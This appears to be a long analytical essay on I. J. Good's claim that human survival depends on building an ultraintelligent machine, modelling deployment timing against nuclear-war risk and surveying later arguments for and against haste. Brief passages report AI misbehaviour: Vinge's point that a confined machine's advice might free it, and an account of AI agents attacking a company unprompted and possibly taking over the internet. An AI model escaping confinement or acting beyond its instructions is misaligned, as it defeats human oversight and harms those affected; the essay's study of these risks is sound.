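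Good and Wiener also made different assumptions about waiting. Wiener's advice to be quite sure of the machine's purpose is easy to accept if nothing terrible happens in the meantime. But if mankind is likely to destroy itself first, as Good feared, becoming quite sure may take too long. Good still needed Wiener's question answered as much as anyone, because if the machine had to be built early, work on its purpose had to start even earlier.

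Good returned to the subject in his 1970 article on the social effects of computers, where he discusses the idea of pulling out the plug and proposes an association to consider the implications of such machines. His six-page paper *Ethical machines*, listed in *AI risk bibliography draft*, followed in 1982.

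## Does the danger of nuclear war justify building the machine early?

On current estimates, the danger of nuclear war does not justify building the machine early. Good never gave the figures needed to settle the question, but other people have since estimated some of them. His argument would succeed if nuclear war were likely enough and almost sure to kill everyone, and a well-informed person in 1963 could believe both.

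Good did not set the argument out step by step. It needs something like these premises:

1. Nuclear war threatens mankind's survival every year.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would end this danger, and nothing else would.
3. Every year without the machine therefore adds to the risk.
4. Building the machine early is less risky than waiting for a safer one.

The first three premises only support building the machine at some time, and the case for hurrying depends on the fourth. If mankind runs a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction every year, it has a 37 per cent chance of lasting another thousand years and almost none of lasting ten thousand. Anyone who wants people to survive "indefinitely", as Good did, has to end such a danger eventually. But they could first spend ten years making the machine safer, with about a 1 per cent risk of extinction in the meantime.

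### A simple model

The background hazard, h, is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that exists whether or not anyone builds the machine. Suppose people can build the machine now, with a chance p₁ that it destroys them. Or they can work on safety for n years and then build it with a smaller chance of failure, p₂. If they wait, they have to survive n dangerous years and then the machine, so waiting is better when

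(1 − h)ⁿ × (1 − p₂) > 1 − p₁

If p₁ is 30 per cent, p₂ is 10 per cent and n is 20 years, building early and waiting give the same chance of survival when h is about 1.25 per cent a year. Building early gives a 70 per cent chance whatever the value of h. Waiting gives a 73.6 per cent chance if h is 1 per cent a year, but only 60.1 per cent if h is 2 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured p₁ or p₂.

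Comparing building now with building in exactly twenty years understates the case for waiting, because people could build as soon as the machine was safe enough. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) concludes that people should wait as long as the relative yearly gain in the chance of success is larger than the background hazard, and build when the two are equal. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can do every kind of intellectual work.) For example, if a year's work raises the chance of success from 80 to 82 per cent, it is worth waiting that year unless the chance of dying during it is more than about 2.5 per cent.

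The next table applies this rule to the same illustrative figures, on the assumption that the chance of failure falls by the same proportion every year, reaches 10 per cent after twenty years and then keeps falling.

| Background hazard per year | Survival if built now | Survival after a 20-year wait | Best wait | Survival with the best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 70% | 88.2% | 51 years | 93.3% |
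| 0.5% | 70% | 81.4% | 23 years | 81.6% |
| 1% | 70% | 73.6% | 12 years | 74.9% |
| 2% | 70% | 60.1% | 2 years | 70.2% |
| 3% | 70% | 48.9% | none | 70% |

If the builders can choose any date, building the machine immediately is best only if the danger from nuclear war is above about 2.3 per cent a year. At 2 per cent, waiting a short time is very slightly better.

### What the model assumes

The model makes several assumptions, and some of them favour haste:

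- A successful machine ends the background hazard completely and at once.
- The background hazard is a chance of extinction, so every nuclear war kills everyone.
- The hazard is the same every year, and hurrying to build the machine does not raise it.
- The machine is dangerous only when people first switch it on.
- People who wait really do make the machine safer, and nobody else builds one in the meantime.

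The result depends heavily on the first assumption. Suppose the hazard is 2 per cent a year and a successful machine only halves it. Humanity's chance of surviving the next hundred years is then 25.6 per cent if it builds now and 26.9 per cent if it waits twenty years, so waiting becomes the better choice, reversing the earlier result. Good gave little reason to expect even a halving. His 1962 scheme, in which the American and Russian machines merge, depends on both governments allowing the merger.

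The second assumption matters even more. The hazard in the model should be the chance of a nuclear war multiplied by the chance that such a war would end mankind. If war has a 2 per cent chance each year and one war in ten would kill everyone, h is only 0.2 per cent, and a twenty-year wait gives an 86.5 per cent chance of survival.

The last assumption is the weakest part of the case for waiting. If a rival will build the machine next year with no safety work, a careful country gains nothing by waiting twenty years. Good suggested in 1998 that competition between nations made the machines' takeover unstoppable. But competition would be a reason for haste even without nuclear weapons, so it is a separate argument from the danger of nuclear war.

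The model also assumes that anyone who tries to build the machine will succeed, which was far from true in 1963. However, Binder points out that if little is lost when an attempt fails, a low chance of success makes the attempt less valuable but cannot turn a good gamble into a bad one.

### How likely is nuclear war, and would it end mankind?

David Gross, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics, gives one of the higher current estimates. In a July press release from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings (2026), he puts the chance of nuclear war at about 2 per cent a year, twice what it was at the end of the twentieth century. He points out that treaties no longer limit the American and Russian arsenals, and that China, France and Britain are expanding theirs.

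If the risk of nuclear war is 2 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one falls to one half after 34 years. The organisers' announcement, *Renewed Warning* (2026), calls this the half-life of "our civilization". In an earlier lecture, Gross called it the half-life of humanity, which Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war* explains as a 50 per cent chance that the species will be extinct in little more than three decades. This explanation equates nuclear war with extinction, as Good's survival claim must if he meant it literally. With the illustrative figures and Gross's 2 per cent, building the machine early gives mankind a better chance of survival than waiting twenty years only if a nuclear war would have more than a five-in-eight chance of ending mankind.

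The largest survey of specialists gives lower figures. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent, the median superforecaster 1 per cent, and a sample of the American public 10 per cent. The paper also converts several earlier forecasts into yearly rates. In 2005, for example, 79 security experts put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20 per cent, or 2.2 per cent a year. No attack occurred in that period.

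Very few surveys ask about extinction, but a 2022 forecasting tournament did. Teams of experts and superforecasters discussed their predictions and tried to change one another's minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, the median nuclear expert gave an 8 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100, but only a 0.55 per cent chance that they would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The superforecasters put these chances at 4 per cent and 0.074 per cent.

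The next table spreads these forecasts evenly over the years they cover.

| Who made the estimate | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack | 2.2% |
| Gross, 2026 | Nuclear war | about 2% |
| Nuclear experts, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat | 0.68% |
| Experts, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | 0.25% |
| Nuclear experts, 2022 | More than a tenth of mankind killed | 0.11% |
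| Superforecasters, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | 0.05% |
| Nuclear experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.007% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.001% |

The break-even hazard of 1.25 per cent is about 180 times the nuclear experts' estimate for extinction. If they are right, a twenty-year delay is worthwhile even if the work done in that time lowers the machine's chance of failure by only a tenth of a percentage point. Counting any war with 10 million deaths as the end of mankind would raise the hazard to only 0.25 per cent, a fifth of the break-even figure.

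The forecasters doubted that a war would kill everyone, because most targets are in the Northern Hemisphere and some people live in places nobody would bomb, such as remote Pacific islands. They disagreed mainly about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would ruin harvests. Some thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a worldwide war would. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and calls it careless to describe nuclear war as an existential risk, meaning one that could end mankind or permanently ruin its future.

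All these figures are opinions. Scouras says estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. Only 13 nuclear experts answered the tournament's question about extinction, and people are bad at judging chances well below one in a hundred. The experts could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but Good's argument holds only if they are wrong by a factor of more than a hundred or if waiting would do very little to make the machine safer.

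Good had none of these surveys in 1963. If he believed, as some serious people did at the time, that a nuclear war was likely within a few decades and would kill everyone, the hazard in his model would have been several per cent a year, and with the illustrative figures he would have been right to hurry.

### Sixty-one years without a nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 61 years since 1965, and the strength of this evidence for a low annual risk can be measured by Good's own method. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of 61 years without one would have been 0.99⁶¹, or 54 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, it would have been 4.4 per cent. The record is therefore about 12 times as probable if the annual risk was 1 per cent, a weight of evidence of about 11 decibans. Someone who thought the two figures equally likely in 1965 should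 now give odds of about 12 to 1 on the 1 per cent figure.

The same record is weak evidence for choosing among the lower hazards. It favours 1 per cent over 2 per cent by only 2.7 decibans, which doesn't quite double the odds, and it favours zero over 1 per cent by no more than that.

Statisticians have standard rules for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, but these also disagree here. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary war and one imaginary peaceful year to the record, which gives 1/63, or 1.6 per cent a year. A rule based on the work of Harold Jeffreys adds half of each and gives 0.8 per cent. The break-even figure of 1.25 per cent lies between the two. In the 2022 tournament, too, forecasters found that different ways of counting changed their estimates by a factor of ten or more.

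Near misses also provide some evidence about the risk of nuclear war. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Some forecasters have listed such incidents and estimated each one's chance of ending in war. Ten incidents with a 5 per cent chance each would mean a 40 per cent chance of at least one war, or about 0.8 per cent a year since 1965. But the 5 per cent is a guess, and a false alarm caught in time could equally be evidence that the safeguards work.

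Starting the count in 1965 also leaves out the Cuban missile crisis. If Kennedy was right to put the odds of war between one in three and even, those two weeks carried as much risk as forty to seventy years at 1 per cent a year. Most of the danger probably comes from short crises like this one, and assuming the same risk every year hides that.

### Could only survivors have noticed?

A well-known objection is that a peaceful record should give us no comfort. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count the years, so everyone who counts them will find that mankind survived, however dangerous those years were. On this view, given that somebody is looking at it, a peaceful record is just as probable at 5 per cent as at 1 per cent, and its weight of evidence is zero decibans. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom made a related argument in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), that people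 systematically underestimate the frequency of disasters that would have left no observers.

The usual reply uses the philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all miss. He could not have noticed the result if they had hit him, but he still has good reason to think they missed on purpose, because his survival was far more probable if they did. Similarly, someone alive in 1965 could have worked out that they were much more likely to see 2026 if the hazard was low, so seeing 2026 is evidence that it was. The objection is more persuasive for people born later, who could not have been around to see a different outcome, though they can use the older person's reasoning. Philosophers still disagree about such cases, and Teruji Thomas argued against the objection in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024).

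The dispute matters very little for nuclear war, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors who remembered them. The nuclear experts' two forecasts for 2100 imply that perhaps 7 per cent of the worst wars would cause extinction. If we accept the objection in full but apply it only to those 7 per cent, the evidence favouring a 1 per cent hazard over a 5 per cent one falls from 10.9 decibans to 10.2.

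The objection would be strongest if every nuclear war caused extinction, as Good's argument requires. Someone who accepts both the objection and that premise can't use the peaceful record to show that the risk of nuclear war is either low or high, so they would need other evidence to justify haste.

### Could anything else reduce the danger?

The second premise is that only the machine would end the danger. This may be true, since no treaty has come close to abolishing nuclear weapons, and even if one abolished them, people would still know how to make them. But the argument for haste fails if an alternative brings the hazard below the break-even figure for long enough for people to make the machine safer, even if the danger remains. In the illustrative case, cutting the hazard from 2 per cent to 1 per cent would make a twenty-year wait better than building now.

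The median expert surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought that six policies together would halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, and the median superforecaster put the reduction at 42 per cent. The two most popular policies were a secure communications network linking the leaders of all the nuclear-armed states, and "failsafe reviews", in which each state looks for ways its weapons might go off by accident or mistake. The median expert expected the network to reduce the risk by 25 per cent and the reviews by 20 per cent.

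The experts gave each of these two policies only a 15 per cent chance of adoption. They thought that spending $500 million to persuade governments would raise this to 25 per cent for the network and 30 per cent for the reviews. Good suggested spending the same sum on the machine in 1962, though a dollar then bought about ten times as much. A telephone network is a modest invention compared with an ultraintelligent machine, but people already know how to build one, and it is very unlikely to cause human extinction.

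Deterrence is the other alternative. Survey respondents who were less worried emphasised how long it had worked, and they assumed that most nuclear-armed states would act rationally. But deterrence requires each side to keep the weapons that make the danger possible.

Arms control has a mixed record. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, but Gross says that governments have ended almost all the major disarmament agreements of the past fifty years or let them lapse. Scouras says that we often do not know whether a measure such as cutting arsenals makes war more or less likely. Good could fairly reply that such measures are temporary, whereas his machine might solve the problem permanently. This is a strong reason to want the machine eventually, but people need only temporary measures while they make it safe.

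### State risks and step risks

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a dangerous situation, so it grows with the time people spend there. A step risk comes from making a change, and waiting doesn't reduce it unless someone uses the time to make the change safer. The nuclear standoff is mainly a state risk, and building the first ultraintelligent machine is mainly a step risk. Good's argument amounts to saying that people should build the machine soon to shorten the time they live under the threat of nuclear war.

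Gan (2026) applies the distinction to AI itself in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Each advance to a stronger model carries a step risk, and keeping a model in use carries a state risk, so the machine can remain dangerous long after people first switch it on. Slowing development does not reduce the step risk and prolongs the state risk, unless researchers use the time to make the models safer. Nobody has measured how productive that research is.

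Gan's numerical example uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if development goes at full speed. The chance falls to 8 per cent if a company first puts its computers to work on safety and then resumes development, delaying every advance by no more than a year. With these figures in the simple model, a year's wait is worthwhile unless the background hazard is above 73 per cent. The example depends on the group's judgements, and if safety research achieved nothing, there would be no reason to wait.

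### Growth and extinction

Economists have studied a broader version of Good's question: whether faster technological progress makes extinction more or less likely. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) begin with a model in which the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. In this model, humanity must pass through dangerous levels of technology to reach a safe one, so faster progress shortens the time spent in danger, while stopping at any dangerous level makes catastrophe certain eventually. They add that sending the world back to 1924 would mostly make it go through the same nuclear standoffs again.

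This is the closest the formal literature comes to Good's first three premises, but the benefit of speed can be small. In one example, the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year and mankind has a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival. Suddenly advancing technology by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. If an ultraintelligent machine provided this advance but had more than about a 1.1 per cent chance of killing everyone, mankind would be more likely to survive without it.

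Their result also applies to progress in all technologies together, whereas Good wanted to hurry just one. They find that speed has an unclear effect on risks that come from the act of developing something new. Ignoring any change in safety policy, they suppose that the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of development raised to a power ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed halves the time development takes but multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ, so it multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ−1). Speed therefore makes no difference if ζ is 1, but doubling it doubles the risk if ζ is 2. An intelligence explosion seems more like the second case, because people would have less time to notice a mistake in one machine before it designed the next.

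Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that richer societies will spend more on safety, which is another reason to favor faster growth. A commenter on an early draft, in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that even rich countries may spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. The objection fits the nuclear standoff, since the United States and the Soviet Union both built more weapons as they grew richer.

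In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones of Stanford University asks when people should continue rapid progress in AI and when they should stop, given that it could make them much richer or kill them all. The answer depends heavily on how much extra wealth is worth to people who are already rich. If AI would also help them live longer, they should accept a much larger risk. Models of this kind usually include no danger from halting progress, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out that halting isn't safe if a dangerous technology already exists. In a newer version of their paper, they conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may be high.

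### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes an argument that sounds much like Good's. He compares building a superintelligent machine to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average, and a successful machine would extend this to 1,400 by curing disease and ageing. Building it at once then increases their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 per cent, because 3 per cent of 1,400 years is about 40.

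When Bostrom allows for waiting, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the machine starts out very dangerous and safety work is slow. He expects safety work to progress fastest once researchers can study the actual machine and get its help. He therefore often favours developing it quickly, then pausing briefly before using it fully ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). This resembles Good's hope that the machine would tell us how to control it, but Bostrom sets aside time to check the answer.

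Bostrom's result depends on the risk of ordinary death. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a risk of about 2.5 per cent a year, roughly 350 times the nuclear experts' figure for extinction. That is just high enough to make building at once the best choice in the illustrative model. But this risk cannot support Good's claim, which is about the survival of mankind, because people who die of ageing leave children behind.

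Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. In an online note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse which date would give mankind the best chance of survival, but left this to future work, which may never happen. He had already shown in 2003 that even a very long delay can be right for someone who cares about future generations, if it makes extinction less likely. He also warns that machines just short of superintelligence might raise the stakes of rivalry between countries and set off a major war, a danger also present in the first stage of Good's 1962 scheme.

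### Why governments may hurry anyway

Binder's model helps to explain why a government might build the machine too early even if it understood all this. If the chance of failure falls by a fixed proportion r each year, the best time to build is when that chance reaches

p = h / (h + r)

If the background hazard is 0.1 per cent a year and safety improves by 10 per cent a year, people should wait until the chance of failure is about 1 per cent. But a government that fears nuclear attack is likely to count the danger to its own country, which is larger than the danger to mankind. If it puts that danger at 1 per cent a year, then by the same formula it should build when the chance of failure is still 9 per cent.

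Better safety methods can then make matters worse. Suppose the machine has a 12 per cent chance of destroying everyone, so the government does not build it. Researchers then publish a method that reduces the chance to 8 per cent. The government now builds the machine, and mankind faces an 8 per cent risk of extinction that it would have avoided if the method had stayed unknown for a few more years.

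## Who has argued since that survival requires building such a machine?

Several people have argued that mankind needs a superintelligent machine soon, but few of them connect the idea with Good. The danger they describe is usually advanced nanotechnology, a rival country or ordinary death, rather than nuclear war. Writers who do cite Good mostly use his idea of an intelligence explosion and leave out the claim about survival that opens his paper.

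### How the sentence dropped out of view

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge did much to revive Good's idea. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA symposium in March, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly after. He quotes Good's definition of the machine, his account of the intelligence explosion, his proviso about keeping the machine under control, and his forecast that it would probably be built in the twentieth century, but not his claim about survival.

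Vinge was writing about how people might survive an ultraintelligent machine, so Good's claim that survival depends on building one was of little use to him. He thought Good had understood the intelligence explosion but had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be mankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He also doubted that people could confine a machine and safely use its advice. A machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have nearly two years to plan for every minute they spent reading its answer, and its advice might "incidentally" set it free.

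Later writers made similar choices. In the abstract of *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues credit Good with the idea of machines that make themselves smarter, then turn directly to the risk of catastrophe. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) list him among researchers who expect such machines "sometime in this century", although he expected them in the twentieth century. Yudkowsky opens *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) with Good's paper but starts the quotation at the definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

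Barrat wrote in 2013 that people almost always leave out both the opening sentence and the control proviso. He seems to be right about the opening sentence, but the proviso is left out less often. Vinge includes it, as does Bostrom in *Superintelligence*.

The most likely reason is that Good made the survival claim outside the famous paragraph and gave no argument for it, so there is little to quote. The Cold War had also ended by 1993, so readers could no longer infer the danger he hadn't named as easily as in 1965.

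### Nanotechnology in place of the bomb

The argument returned in the late 1990s, this time in response to a different threat. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler had described machines the size of molecules that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. An army might use them as weapons, or they might multiply out of control and consume all living things, a disaster known as "grey goo". Drexler also discussed artificial intelligence, and whether it or molecular machines would come first was a "perennial question" at the Foresight Institute's conferences, according to the institute's *Nanotech and AI*.

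Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist of artificial intelligence who was then about twenty, thought human survival depended on whether artificial intelligence or nanotechnology came first. In *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he estimated that at the current rate of progress nanotechnology would arrive in about 2010 and artificial intelligence in about 2020. He thought nanotechnological war would probably follow the arrival of nanotechnology and might kill everyone. He therefore wanted programmers to build a "seed AI", a program that redesigns itself to become more intelligent, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He thought this was possible because money and volunteers could speed up programming more easily than rival technologies such as copying a human brain into a computer.

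In a 1999 message reproduced in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, he gave mankind no more than a 30 per cent chance of surviving. His most realistic date for the machine was 2020, but he expected nanotechnological war before 2015. His most optimistic date for the machine was 2006, but he thought the war could come as early as 2003. Since the war came first in both comparisons, he saw mankind's hope in a fast project and a slow arms race.

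This is very close to Good's survival claim, but Yudkowsky added the danger, the deadline and a probability, which Good had left out. He judged nuclear war to be the smaller danger. He wrote that it would probably not wipe out mankind, since Australia might survive, and that after ten to fifty years people would face the same race between nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. He suggested storing knowledge about artificial intelligence where it would outlast a nuclear war, so that the survivors could do better in the second race.

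Bostrom (2003) makes the argument more carefully in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. If people develop superintelligence before nanotechnology, it may protect them from nanotechnology's dangers. If they develop nanotechnology first, they have to survive both, because someone will probably build superintelligence eventually. He concludes that the safest course is to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

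Suppose that superintelligence has a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone whenever it arrives, and that nanotechnology has a 20 per cent chance if it arrives first. Mankind then has a 70 per cent chance of surviving if superintelligence comes first, and 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 per cent if it comes second. The argument for superintelligence coming first depends on the 30 per cent staying the same. If the extra years let researchers reduce it to 10 per cent, the chance of surviving when superintelligence comes second rises to 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent, and it is better for nanotechnology to come first. Bostrom asks for both care and speed, but does not say what to do when taking more care means going more slowly.

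Bostrom's argument relies on building the machine before the danger arrives. Good could not argue this about the nuclear bomb, which already existed when he wrote, so he needed a machine that could end a present danger. Bostrom's list of things a superintelligence could probably develop includes weaponry capable of "safely disarming a nuclear power". That would be a way out of a nuclear standoff, but only for whoever controlled the machine.

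Bostrom also went beyond Good's proviso on control. He wanted designers to give the machine a friendly top goal, and argued that it would keep that goal because changing it would make the goal less likely to be achieved. Like the remedy Good proposed in 1958, this works only for a machine with a clearly identified goal.

Bostrom calls superintelligence perhaps the last invention people will ever need to make. This is nearly Good's phrase, but Bostrom does not cite Good. He may have taken it from Vinge's essay, which he cites and which quotes the line. That would suggest that Good's account of the intelligence explosion influenced Bostrom, but not that Bostrom took the survival argument from him.

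The nanotechnological deadline passed without a nanotechnological war, and nobody has built self-replicating weapons of the kind Drexler described. Artificial intelligence has meanwhile advanced a great deal, so the two technologies are arriving in the order Yudkowsky wanted. Anyone who had rushed a dangerous machine into use in 2005 to beat nanotechnology would have taken the risk unnecessarily.

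*Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* also mocks the arithmetic behind such appeals. If the future could hold 10⁵² lives, even a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of saving it is worth a trillion lives on average. At $3,000 to save a life, donors should by this reasoning be willing to spend $3 quadrillion. The post ends with a request for some of the money. Good's megakeynes could be mocked in the same way, though this doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

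### Yudkowsky changes his mind

In 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that people could not be "picky, at all" about what kind of superhuman intelligence they got. He proposed a seed AI that would improve itself until it could decide what to do next. He wanted his supporters to resist any attempt to regulate such work and to evade any rules that governments passed.

He soon began working on making the machine friendly, and in a series of autobiographical essays in 2008 he treated his early attitude as a grave mistake. He had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself what was right. Once he stopped believing this, he saw a machine built in a hurry as a likely cause of extinction.

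Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on training the most powerful AI systems in *Time* in March 2023. He wrote that nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to enforce it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his book with Nate Soares, argues that building a superintelligent machine would kill everyone.

Good most probably wanted the machine as a way to avoid nuclear war. Yudkowsky would now accept a higher risk of nuclear war to prevent the machine from being built. His view of nuclear war has changed much less than his view of the machine, since he already thought in 1999 that such a war would leave survivors. Anyone who thinks that a nuclear war would leave survivors and that the machine would leave none has to reject Good's claim, even if war is quite likely.

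### A rival will build it first

Vinge argued in 1993 that rivalry would make the machine impossible to stop. He wrote that every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that passing laws against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Good gave the same reason in 1998 when he said that the machines would take over, but neither of them was recommending a race.

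In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected that by about 2027 AI systems could do the work of AI researchers. Huge numbers of these systems would then make years of progress in months, and the resulting superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps enough to destroy an enemy's nuclear deterrent. He feared that China would steal the technology from poorly guarded American companies. He wanted tight security, a government-led project to build superintelligence, and an American lead large enough to leave time for safety work.

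Aschenbrenner opens a chapter with Good's passage on the intelligence explosion but leaves out the survival claim. His own argument resembles that claim, because both men hope that an early machine will save people from a conflict between great powers.

Aschenbrenner, though, is mainly concerned with the survival of free countries, which the machine would protect by making their side stronger. In his 1962 plan, Good wanted the American and Russian machines to merge under the United Nations. Aschenbrenner does propose sharing the benefits and offering other countries a settlement, but only after the United States and its allies are clearly ahead.

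The danger also has a different cause. The nuclear weapons of 1963 would have been just as dangerous without the idea of an ultraintelligent machine. A rival's superintelligence is dangerous only if the rival builds it, and one reason to build it is the fear that the other side will. An agreement not to build would therefore remove the whole reason for haste, if each side could check that the other was keeping it.

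The physicist Max Tegmark replied to arguments of this kind in *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024). He called the contest a suicide race, because people are closer to building such machines than to knowing how to control them. If the winner cannot control the machine, it matters little which country wins. This objection is strong against anyone who expects control to fail, but weaker against Aschenbrenner, who thought the control problem solvable and feared that a close race would leave no time to solve it.

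*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) raised another difficulty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that if the United States tried to build a machine that could dominate a rival, the rival would spy on the project, then sabotage it secretly, then attack it openly with cyberweapons, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Since each side can do this to the other, neither should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear strategists' term "mutual assured destruction".

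The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a country retaliates after a nuclear attack, which it can hardly mistake. To stop a rival's superintelligence, it would have to act beforehand, on uncertain reports of how close the rival was. It would lose the contest if it waited too long, and it might bomb a nuclear-armed country over a false alarm.

### The people who die in the meantime

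The other common argument for haste is that a superintelligent machine would cure diseases, so delaying it would let people die. The investor Marc Andreessen put this bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), calling deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Bostrom argued it much more carefully in 2026, comparing the development of such a machine to risky surgery.

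Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues for slowing down AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), even though he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He writes at the start of the essay that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later.

A rough calculation shows how both can be reasonable. About 60 million of the world's roughly eight billion people die each year. Even if a successful machine would prevent every death from the day it started, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of the machine killing everyone by more than three-quarters of a percentage point. If the machine would prevent fewer deaths, fewer lives would be lost by waiting. The deaths are a serious reason not to waste time, but they justify haste only if a year's work on safety achieves very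 little.

Good also expected rapid medical progress but did not give it as a reason to build the machine soon. The delay argument is about whether particular people survive, while he wrote about the survival of man.

*Why safety is not safe*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes an argument closer to Good's. It argues that civilisations have often declined through forces that nobody understood at the time, while others outside carried on, but that globalisation may soon leave nobody outside. Rapid progress could let people settle other planets this century, so that no single collapse would end humanity. Like Good's paper, the post gives mankind's long-term survival as the reason for speed, but its remedy is progress in general rather than an ultraintelligent machine in particular. Settling other planets would also give little protection against a hostile superintelligence that could follow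 the settlers.

### The dispute over pace in 2026

In January 2026 Amodei still argued that democracies had to move fast enough to stay ahead of autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. By September he wanted AI companies to slow down.

Amodei gave two reasons. First, AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, which he said had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. The first reason describes the beginning of Good's intelligence explosion. Good expected the machine's great value to come from that explosion, whereas Amodei thinks it could happen too fast for people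 to control the machines.

Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, which Anthropic has committed to. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach verifiable agreements with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe.

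He also says he did not support a pause in 2023 because the systems of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the value of a delay depends on having systems worth studying. This partly supports Good's claim, because no such systems existed in 1963 and a delay then would have taught researchers little about safety.

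Amodei still makes the rivalry argument in the essay. He warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips or the equipment for making them, as Stan reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). His plan would use the American lead to gain time for safety, much as Aschenbrenner proposed, but would start using that time now.

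Karpf (2026), one of several critics of the plan, agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position could gain from rules that held its competitors back. This is a good reason for someone else to set the pace, but it does not show that the present pace is safe.

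President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after the essay appeared. He said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. In China's *Global Times*, Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was important to stay ahead. In these statements, all three argued from national advantage, and none said that mankind needs the machine to survive.

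The Chinese response was also hostile. The Foreign Ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering, and the *Global Times*, a state-backed newspaper, called his essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back. It also argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. This argument has some merit, because a country with no part in making the rules has little reason to follow them. Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down.

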